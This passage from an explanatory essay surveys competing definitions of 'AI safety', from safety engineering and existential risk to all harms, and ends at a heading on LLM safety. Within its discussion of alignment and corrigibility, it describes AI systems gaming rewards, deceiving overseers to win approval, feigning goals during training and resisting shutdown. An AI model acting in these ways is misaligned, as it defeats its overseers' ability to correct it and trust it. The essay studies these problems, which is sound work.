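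They see two benefits. Risk assessors can consider a fuller range of harms and how these interact. Developers have to state which harms their safety cases cover, because the word "safe" no longer makes that obvious.

The wider meaning of "AI safety" causes problems mostly for the field itself. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that a 2023 international declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the result to asking America's workplace safety regulator to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off workers. Other researchers want to work on safe AI without joining the movements they associate with existential risk. Fearnley and Habli also mention *safetywashing*, in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. They do not say whether the widening is good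 or bad overall. Returning to the older meaning would also cause problems, because it leaves out much of the theoretical and governance work that people now call AI safety.

Fearnley and Habli's account is least convincing on existential risk. Extinction would kill everyone, and preventing deaths has always been central to safety engineering. They point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human control over the future, which is missing from safety engineering's older list of harms. But someone who worries only about extinction could reasonably say they are using "safety" in its old sense, applied to a much larger accident.

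Extinction is hard to include in risk calculations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that its severity would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible probability of it would outweigh every other risk. The paper suggests using ALARP to avoid this problem. This doesn't quite work, because ALARP compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. To use ALARP here, an engineer would first have to put a finite value on human survival.

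### The charge of borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, are more hostile. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that developers adopt the vocabulary of safety engineering while removing its meaning. They focus on three terms.

- **Safety.** Engineers ask what hazards arise when a system does a particular job in a particular place. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers instead use the word for alignment, or for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.
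- **Safety case.** Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to a target for robustness that is "based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this gets things backwards. Society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and the safety case should then show that the system stays within that limit.
- **Red-teaming.** In cybersecurity, this is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that such probing can't show that a system meets its safety requirements, because nobody has specified the setting in which it must meet them.

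They think the words matter because officials may take them at face value. A military buyer who hears that a product has a safety case may assume it meets the standards the term implies, and so approve a product that has only "a veneer of safety". They also object that developers decide how much risk other people will bear. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk.

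The criticism is partly justified, because a claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" is hard to test if nobody defines a catastrophe or gives an acceptable probability for one. Khlaaf and Myers West also claim that the looser terms serve to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but differences in wording are weak evidence of motive. Researchers who borrow a term may misunderstand it or need it for a new problem.

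*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a milder version of the charge. It argues that safety cases for the most advanced models focus too much on the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they justify their confidence mainly by the decisions they made throughout the design. The paper also finds the choice of hazards inconsistent. One influential proposal counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, and it is unclear why the same flaw should not count as a hazard when the harm is smaller. The paper still recommends repairing these safety cases rather than abandoning them.

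The people who brought safety cases to advanced AI were fairly open about the method's limits. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal, listed sixteen example arguments that a developer might use. It rated each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument received the top rating on all three, and the paper said that strong arguments for such systems would probably need new research. This openness partly answers the accusation of emptying the term of meaning, but it does not answer the complaint about leaving everything to the moment of release.

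### Systems without a fixed use

Developers of general-purpose AI argue more convincingly that the older methods need a specific context of use, which general-purpose models don't have. A company that trains a language model cannot list the hazards of triage, tax advice and aircraft maintenance all at once, and a customer may later find a use that nobody has thought of.

Khlaaf and Myers West would take this as a reason not to call the model safe. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) had earlier proposed an "operational design domain" for AI. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions a car is designed to drive in, such as certain roads and weather. A hospital could similarly approve a language model only for sorting adult patients in English.

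This works for triage, but some hazards are worrying in almost any setting. A model might help somebody develop a biological weapon, or behave well only while people are testing it. Habli and colleagues accept that developers should look for such capabilities before anyone knows how customers will use the model, but they add that a capability does no harm on its own. A model that explains how to make a toxin contributes to a poisoning only if someone has the motive and the materials, so these hazards also depend on context, which in this case is society as a whole.

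They therefore propose that the developer establish, with high confidence, that the model does not behave in these ways, without calling it "safe" or "unsafe", and that whoever deploys the model assess its safety as soon as the use is clear. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims about a system's capabilities from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. In the triage example, the developer would make the claims about capabilities, and the hospitals would show that two severe errors a year are tolerable if a nurse checks every patient.

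The hospitals would still have trouble with their half. As Habli points out, organisations that deploy a general-purpose model often have no access to the model or its training data, so they cannot accurately estimate how likely it is to cause harm. They could measure its errors in use, but they would have to start counting again if the developer updated the model.

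## AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe

The catastrophe view concerns failures that would leave nobody to learn from them, unlike a hospital's triage errors, which the hospital survives. Its holders think that if AI could kill everyone, or permanently take away people's power to decide their own future, this problem deserves its own name, researchers and methods. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, calls this work *AI existential safety* and defines it as preventing AI from posing risks that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse.

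### The case for a separate problem

Natural disasters have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of it happening in the next century at about

(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1%.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use this estimate to argue that if humanity does die out this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. Their candidates include bioterrorism, climate change, nuclear winter and AI. The calculation is a reason to worry about technology in general, so the case about AI needs a further argument. Burden and colleagues summarise the one that writers had developed by 2014:

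1. AI will improve in a sudden jump, producing a system that pursues goals, is far more intelligent than people and can dominate the world.
2. Almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe.
3. So unless its designers are very careful, building it will lead to catastrophe.

The claim about goals depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as having more resources and not being switched off, are useful for nearly any purpose. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who interferes. Asking for only a million paperclips might not help, because the system could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly and might use the whole planet to keep recounting.

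Critics have questioned most of this argument. New technologies are usually slight improvements on earlier versions, so a sudden jump would be unusual. Advanced AI might consist of many limited services instead of one general system. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares the claim about goals to noticing that most possible designs for an aeroplane have at least one window open. Engineers don't pick a design at random, and AI developers might also avoid dangerous designs.

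Burden and colleagues think a weaker form of the argument still holds, because gradual progress could also end badly, companies have commercial reasons to build general systems that pursue goals, and a system good at deception could hide its aims until it was powerful. They cite one evaluation that put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Critch and Krueger quote, also found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of a long-run outcome as bad as extinction. Both figures are people's judgements, because nobody has the kind of record of past cases that lets the hospitals calculate a rate.

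However, the case doesn't require a high probability. By the usual formula for risk, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the people who would never be born.

People who hold this view also have reasons to think that ordinary safety work alone will not deal with this risk. Strict regulation usually follows a disaster, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that waiting for one can only help prevent a repeat. Krueger (2023) argues in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that companies have too little incentive to pay for protection that benefits everyone. A method that works on today's systems may also fail on more capable ones, and Critch and Krueger warn that it would then give people a false sense of security. A developer could test a weak system thousands of times and still know little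 about how a much stronger one would behave.

### How the labels changed

People worried about AI causing a catastrophe before the term "AI safety" was in use. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The writer Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction in a 1993 essay on the same theme. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build what he called "Friendly AI". It later switched to studying the dangers, and since 2012 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then brought these ideas to a wide audience.

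David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

The term is older than that. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining it in a 2011 paper on "artificial intelligence safety engineering". An award notice is weak evidence of who used a phrase first, but the paper's title shows that the phrase existed by then. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) also applied the vocabulary of safety engineering to superintelligent machines in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Krueger's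 date is therefore plausible as the time when a community took up a name that already existed.

Krueger's example of the broadening is Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who wrote about *accidents*. They meant cases where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

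- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask someone about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
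- **Robustness to distributional shift.** The robot's habits from the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these involves superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, which they wrote were unnecessary for discussing accidents and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. This confirms that the paper broadened the subject, but not Krueger's explanation of why, because somebody could prefer practical examples without wanting to make discussion of extinction respectable. The paper also has some continuity with the older work. MIRI later described the paper and its own two research agendas as different approaches to one problem, with a fair amount of overlap.

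The paper's focus on failures in the technical design process has its own critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems with real cases to find aspects of each that the original framework does not adequately address.

At about the same time, "AI alignment" came into use as a narrower label. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a report titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", which fits Krueger's memory fairly well. By his 2021 doctoral thesis, he thought "alignment" had become more popular than "safety" as a term for technical work on existential risk.

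The term "AI existential safety" was a more direct attempt to undo the broadening. Critch and Krueger used it in 2020 to distinguish their subject from the safety of the AI systems of the time, which they considered too limited to threaten humanity's survival. Critch says in a comment (*All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*) that he spent about five years promoting "AI x-safety", where the "x" stands for "existential", as a replacement for "long-term AI safety". Krueger objects to "long-term" because it implies that the danger is far off.

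People disagree about whether "AI safety" originally had a narrow meaning. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reports that a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the term informally for most of the previous decade. He also quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, as saying that safety work by academics and technology companies always covered a wide range of harms. Both accounts may be right about different groups of people.

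### Alignment is not the same as safety

An aligned system pursues the goals or values that its designers or users intend. Krueger's second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), distinguishes *intent alignment* from *value alignment*. Intent alignment means that the AI does what someone intends, as when a translation app translates the text it receives. Value alignment means that it acts in accordance with someone's values even without instructions, which may be much harder. *Don't call it AI alignment* objects that people disagree too deeply about ethics for "human values" to be a usable target.

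Krueger also distinguishes what a system "wants" to do from what it can do. GPT-3, an early base model, could translate "apple" into French if the user first typed a list of fruit with their French names, but it was much less reliable when simply told to translate the word. Alignment techniques turned such models into products, which is why The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that the field seems to be making something people will pay for instead of preventing extinction.

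A system can be aligned with its user but unsafe for other people. When the hospital's chatbot answers the would-be poisoner correctly, it does what its user intended. On a larger scale, Krueger worries about small groups using obedient AI to carry out a coup, and about AI that serves companies interested in profit rather than people. A system can also be misaligned and harmless. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision defeats its designer's purpose, but if it then stands in a corner, it does no harm beyond leaving the office dirty.

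Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, describes safety, control and alignment as increasingly specific problems, so alignment is only part of safety. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines safety more narrowly than most engineers would, as avoiding a loss of control over AI, and treats getting the main benefits of superintelligence as a separate goal.

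Research on alignment is mostly about giving a system the right goals, or limiting the damage if its goals are slightly wrong. Taylor and colleagues (2016) call these two approaches value specification and error tolerance, and admit that the line between them can be blurry. More recent researchers often split the problem of giving a system the right goals in two:

- *Outer alignment* means rewarding the behaviour people actually want. If developers reward an assistant for answers that people approve of, it may learn to win approval by deceiving them.
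- *Inner alignment* means making sure that the trained system really pursues the goal its developers rewarded. A system might do well in training because it has some other goal and is only pretending.

Both approaches run into difficulties with quite simple requests. Amodei and colleagues consider how to stop the cleaning robot from causing side effects. A designer could subtract from its reward a penalty for any change in the office:

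penalty = distance between the office now and the office at the start.

But the robot would then have a reason to prevent every change, including the ones people make. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even this can fail, because doing nothing is not always safe. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

Switching a system off is difficult for a similar reason. Suppose the system tries to maximise a score, and its designers have to decide what score it gets for being shut down. If that score is too low, the system has an incentive to stop people from pressing the off button, and if it's too high, the system has an incentive to make them press it. Burden and colleagues explain that if the designers make the system indifferent between shutdown and carrying on, it has an incentive to take large risks and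 force a shutdown unless those risks turn out very well. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if its overseers can easily correct it, and this example shows why systems aren't automatically corrigible.

Much other work on preventing catastrophe falls outside alignment. Krueger stresses *assurance*, which means finding out whether an AI is trustworthy. He thinks this may be harder than alignment, because developers train goals into a system by trial and error and can't directly inspect them afterwards. Other researchers work on preventing misuse of advanced AI, or study how AI-driven changes in sensors and cyberweapons could make nuclear war more likely. AI governance researchers study rules and institutions, such as norms about when to publish a dangerous model. Even perfect alignment wouldn't settle whose goals the AI should serve.

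### Does a separate name rank the harms?

Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, also wanted people to name the specific danger they mean, such as deepfakes. This is sensible advice, since someone who knows how to test a loan model for bias may not know how to design an off button for a superintelligent machine.

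Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias were broadening the word to end work on extinction risk. He gave no evidence of this motive. If Krueger's history is right, people worried about extinction did much of the broadening themselves.

Some researchers who emphasise catastrophe don't want a completely separate field. Hendrycks and colleagues define ML (machine learning) safety as research to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare but severe. They divide the work into four areas:

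| Area | Aim |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Make models withstand attacks and unusual events |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse, unreliable predictions and hidden behaviour in models |
| Alignment | Build models that represent human values and pursue them safely |
| Systemic safety | Reduce wider dangers in how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks |

*What Is AI Safety?* treats "long-tail" here as roughly another word for "catastrophic", which seems too strong. One example from Hendrycks and colleagues is a self-driving car that has to ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt. A mistake could kill someone, but it wouldn't threaten civilisation. Their definition prioritises extreme events without excluding the ordinary crashes that worry safety engineers.

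Critics object that this sort of emphasis makes present harms seem secondary. Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*, argues that Silicon Valley's speculative concern with alignment misses real harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers. *What Is AI Safety?* similarly argues that defining the field by catastrophe marginalizes work on bias and privacy, and proposes a definition that includes every harm from AI.

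Critch and Krueger had already answered part of this objection. They wrote that they left out many other social problems to keep their report focused, not because they judged those problems less important. They also said they were not arguing that existential safety should override other ethical priorities. They expected some work on existential safety to overlap with work on other problems, because solutions to present-day safety problems might carry over to more powerful systems, and unfairness in how people govern AI could become a matter of survival if AI became powerful enough.

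Their reply is a good defense of the name "existential safety", since a hospital can have a cancer department without implying that heart disease is unimportant. It is a weaker defense of using the general name, "AI safety", for preventing catastrophe alone. If a hospital called its cancer department "the medical department", patients with heart disease would have good reason to complain. Yudkowsky's argument supports having two names, but it doesn't settle which group should keep "AI safety".

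By 2026, Krueger thought "AI safety" was again shorthand for existential safety, while also covering a larger set of concerns. He was more worried about the term's political associations. In 2024, a participant in a meeting of White House advisers on AI had told Albergotti of a fear that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Krueger believes this has since happened. He accuses the Trump administration and technology companies of using the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and says the association has led some people to use "AI security" instead.

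"Alignment" may now sound more reassuring than "safety". A researcher recently told Krueger that he worked only on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Krueger considers the change dangerous because companies can call a model aligned when it only seems aligned to them. He also thinks that AI capable of ending humanity may arrive within the next few years, which would leave little time to check such claims.

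## AI safety as the prevention of every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend using the term "AI safety" for all work to prevent harm from AI, not only work on extinction risk. Under their definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

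The definition concerns aims, so an unsuccessful attempt to make a chatbot less biased still counts, but a faster chip that happens to prevent accidents doesn't. Because the definition includes "development", it covers harm that happens before anyone uses the product, such as pollution from the electricity used in training. It also covers harm of any size, whenever it occurs.

Many researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often don't act on it. Philosophers distinguish a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from an *operative* concept, which determines how they classify things. A researcher might sincerely say that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI, and then treat a paper on biased hiring software as outside the field.

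### Choosing a concept

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning it would be best for "AI safety" to have, rather than what it already means. This method, called *conceptual engineering*, involves deciding what purposes a concept should serve and then revising the concept to serve them better. Feminist philosophers have used a version of it on categories such as gender. Evidence that most people use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe would therefore not refute the Safety Conception. However, the revised meaning can't be too far from ordinary use, or it would just change the subject.

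They think a concept of AI safety should do two things:

- explain why the typical research programmes in AI safety belong to one field
- help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this dispute is about more than words, because the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts politicians consult. They don't claim that a definition hurts anyone directly.

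### What holds the field together

The first test is hard to pass because the methods used in AI safety can have almost nothing in common. The field includes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, and technical work on *anomaly detection*, which means spotting inputs unlike the ones a system was built to handle. The Safety Conception can explain why both belong, since both aim to prevent harm from AI.

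The catastrophe view does worse on this test because most technical AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models. A method for making a model resist misleading inputs could be as useful for a bank as for a future superintelligence. Small and large harms can also have the same cause. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its pretraining data. Putting the two problems in different fields would hide this shared cause.

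The engineering view leaves out research that doesn't use engineers' methods, such as the theory of instrumental convergence and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. But this criticism applies only to a strict version of the view, which defines the field by particular methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognise that if the engineering view required only the aim of preventing harm, it would be the same as their own. Habli's version is fairly close to that, since he includes discrimination and loss of privacy among the harms.

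They also claim that no broader definition could pass the first test, because it would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the field. This seems hasty, because the goal of "making AI good for people" would unite work on AI's harms with work on its benefits, and Hendrycks and colleagues define their own field partly as making machine learning more beneficial. A better objection to such a definition is that it would include much of ordinary AI research.

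### Which concept prevents more harm?

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first prioritizes the projects it expects to prevent the most harm from AI. The second considers only how much a project would help prevent future catastrophes. The third considers every harm, but supports only projects that use engineering methods. Each community also uses its own approach to choose the experts who advise politicians.

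Suppose a funder can afford either a test for biased loan software or a study of deception in future AI. A funder in the first community compares how much harm each project would prevent. A funder in the second chooses the deception study without comparing them, and so will sometimes choose the project that would prevent less harm. A funder in the third makes a similar mistake whenever the best project is in philosophy or law.

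Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the second community would also judge research badly. Work on existing systems is easier to do and to check, but this community would count it as AI safety only if its lessons carried over to future systems. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the one that described its results in terms of future AI would qualify. That would favour people who already held the catastrophe view.

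A narrow definition may also help companies look responsible while neglecting present harms. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community would not have to neglect extinction. It would only stop giving work on preventing extinction *automatic* priority. That work would still come first if preventing catastrophe were the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at even 1% will probably expect that work to come first by a wide margin. The two sides could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about where nearly all the money should go.

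The bigger problem with the argument is that the first community does well partly because Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as choosing projects well. A definition determines which projects belong to a field, but it doesn't make anyone rank them sensibly. Researchers could adopt the Safety Conception and still spend their money on whichever harms were in the news. The comparison also mostly leaves out what happens outside AI safety. If AI ethics has its own funders and conferences, a test for biased loans can get support there, and two specialised fields might prevent more harm than one general field. Settling this would require evidence of how researchers and funders behave under different definitions.

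Some of the paper's practical advice is sensible even if the argument is incomplete. It recommends that research on social and catastrophic harms appear in the same journals and conferences, and that funders consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. Its advice that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams is more doubtful, because ethics includes some work that the paper's own definition leaves out.

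### Where ethics goes beyond safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give several examples of moral questions about AI that even a definition covering every harm leaves out.

One concerns *legitimate power*. Suppose a hospital's managers, without consulting anyone, replace its triage nurses with a model that makes fewer errors. No patient is worse off, but patients may still reasonably ask what right the managers had to decide.

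Another is *justice for people whom AI has already harmed*. Repairing the bank's loan software is safety work because it protects future applicants, but compensating an applicant whom the bank has already refused unfairly is not, because it doesn't prevent another refusal. The bank may also owe her an explanation, even if giving one prevents no further harm. For example, it could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been slightly higher.

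This definition also excludes work on *human flourishing*, such as research on how AI could make new forms of political representation possible, because that work tries to create a benefit. It also excludes much of the research that questions whether an outcome is harmful or whether anyone can measure it, since safety researchers usually take both for granted. For example, a philosopher who asks whether "fairness" can be reduced to a number is doing a different job from an engineer who tries to improve that number.

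On this view, AI safety and AI ethics differ more in their aims than in their subjects. Both cover bias, and one project can belong to both fields. The boundary between them depends on how broadly one defines harm. If being governed without your consent is itself a harm, the question about the hospital's managers is also a question about safety.

### Two groups of researchers

In practice, the two fields are further apart than this account suggests. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the 6,442 contained keywords from both fields. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

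That percentage makes the fields sound more separate than they are, because just over half of these researchers had used both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of researchers appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so it mostly reflects a few prolific people having many co-authors, whatever their field. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

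Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation to two disagreements. Some people in ethics say that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money and attention away from harms that marginalised groups already suffer. Some people in safety say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller don't take sides but suggest joint projects, such as a benchmark (a standard test) that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round its refusals, and to treat different groups fairly.

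Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) provides some evidence on the complaint that safety takes attention away from ethics. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It overtook ethics, whose overall share stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Shares of papers also don't measure funding or political attention.

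The same study found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is partly due to how Silva and Oduro defined the fields. They counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put most work on social bias under ethics. They therefore also looked at the words researchers used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, harm people who speak African American English, but still presented this harm as a matter of ethics.

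This is good evidence for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that the operative concept of AI safety is narrow. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts can't establish that, because researchers may be using the vocabulary of the conference where they hope to publish.

The choice of category can have consequences outside universities. Many leading AI developers publish frameworks listing which dangerous capabilities would require them to add protections. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it.

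### What AI safety papers cover

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) test the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They think this idea drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

They searched two databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works. They then read the abstracts, and later the full texts, and removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't show a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 papers.

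They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A model misreads a blurred image |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what a system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want |
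| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody alters an input to fool a model |
| Changing conditions | The world stops resembling the training data |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that directly discussed extinction were in the last and smallest group. Most research was practical, and the largest group of methods was algorithms that researchers had built and tested, for example to classify images correctly despite errors in the training data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural continuation of older work on the safety of technology, but they don't want researchers to ignore existential risk. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh recommends continuing to consider unlikely catastrophes while giving more prominence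 to risks that people can already measure and reduce.

The review shows that academics have done a great deal of safety work that has no obvious connection with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The search term "robust" was bound to bring in many papers about noisy data, whose writers may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, where people worried about catastrophe publish much of their work. The search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

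The review also doesn't clearly support the all-harms view. Its search terms didn't include "bias" or "fairness", and most of the eight risks would be familiar to a safety engineer. The review only partly supports the engineering view, because it excluded papers that each covered a single narrow use, which is where proponents of that view think people should assess safety.

Silva and Oduro's later and much larger collection gives a similar result about catastrophe. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about keeping control of AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming or alignment training. Some of these may also have been motivated by concern about catastrophe, since the papers were counted by topic and not by motive. For example, someone may study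 the inside of a model because they fear that a future model will deceive people.

### When every concern is "safety"

Critics such as Tasioulas and Albergotti had already complained that "AI safety" had come to cover too much. Fearnley and Habli add that a very broad term can make it harder to see conflicts between the things it covers. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives more accurate doses if it keeps every patient's full history, but keeping the histories puts privacy at risk. If "safe" means both accurate and private, a single safety score could hide the choice the hospital has to make. Separate fields can also make it clearer who is responsible for what.

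People can hold the all-harms view without combining accuracy and privacy in one score, just as a doctor can regard both pain and infection as medical problems without measuring them on the same scale. But people who adopt a broad definition still need more specific terms for everyday use, which the definition alone doesn't provide.

Chen (2023) worries instead, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, that the word “safety” can limit the solutions people consider. Once people describe a problem as one of safety, the natural remedies are audits, technical standards and reporting requirements. These may improve the accuracy of software that monitors warehouse workers without raising the question of whether employers should monitor them so closely.

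Chen draws a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs, and defined safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made police violence seem legitimate as long as it followed proper procedures. Reformers who might have challenged the system instead helped to modernise it, and the prison population later grew enormously.

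One parallel can't show that the same will happen with AI, and in many cases an audit is what people need. But Chen identifies a problem that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't solve. They agree that questions of power aren't naturally questions about harm. If politicians organise their whole AI policy around safety, those questions may get less attention, however good the definition of "safety" is.

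### A word that people can share

*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes AI safety as both more central to technology policy than before and more contested. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) suggests that a term can be useful even while people dispute it. It calls AI safety a *boundary object*, something that different groups understand loosely enough to cooperate on without agreeing exactly what it means. For example, the US government's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI, so people who cared about only one of these could support the same document.

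This is nearly the opposite of conceptual engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt one good definition, while Wang thinks the word is useful partly because it lacks one. The two approaches could suit different stages of the same work. A vague word may help bring people together, but they will need a more precise one if they go on to write a law.

Wang gives an example of how meanings can diverge at that stage. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem, whereas California's 2024 bill SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet either document's standard without meeting the other's.

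He also thinks that cooperation under a vague term can hide trade-offs. American limits on selling advanced chips to China appeal to people who want to win a technological race and to people who want to slow the spread of dangerous AI. Both groups can call the policy "safety". But if the limits make relations with China more hostile, they could increase the risk of catastrophe that the second group wants to reduce.

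Wang and Chen even draw opposite lessons from the same speech. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Chen thinks Harris's call for action on the "full spectrum" of risks tied the people who work on present harms to an agenda that may not suit them. Wang thinks Harris used the summit's own vocabulary to ask whose safety the summit was about.

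## LLM safety: what it covers and how it is done

A company that releases a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot should and shouldn't tell people. LLM safety consists largely of making these decisions, building them into the model and the software around it, and testing whether the chatbot follows them.

### What the field includes

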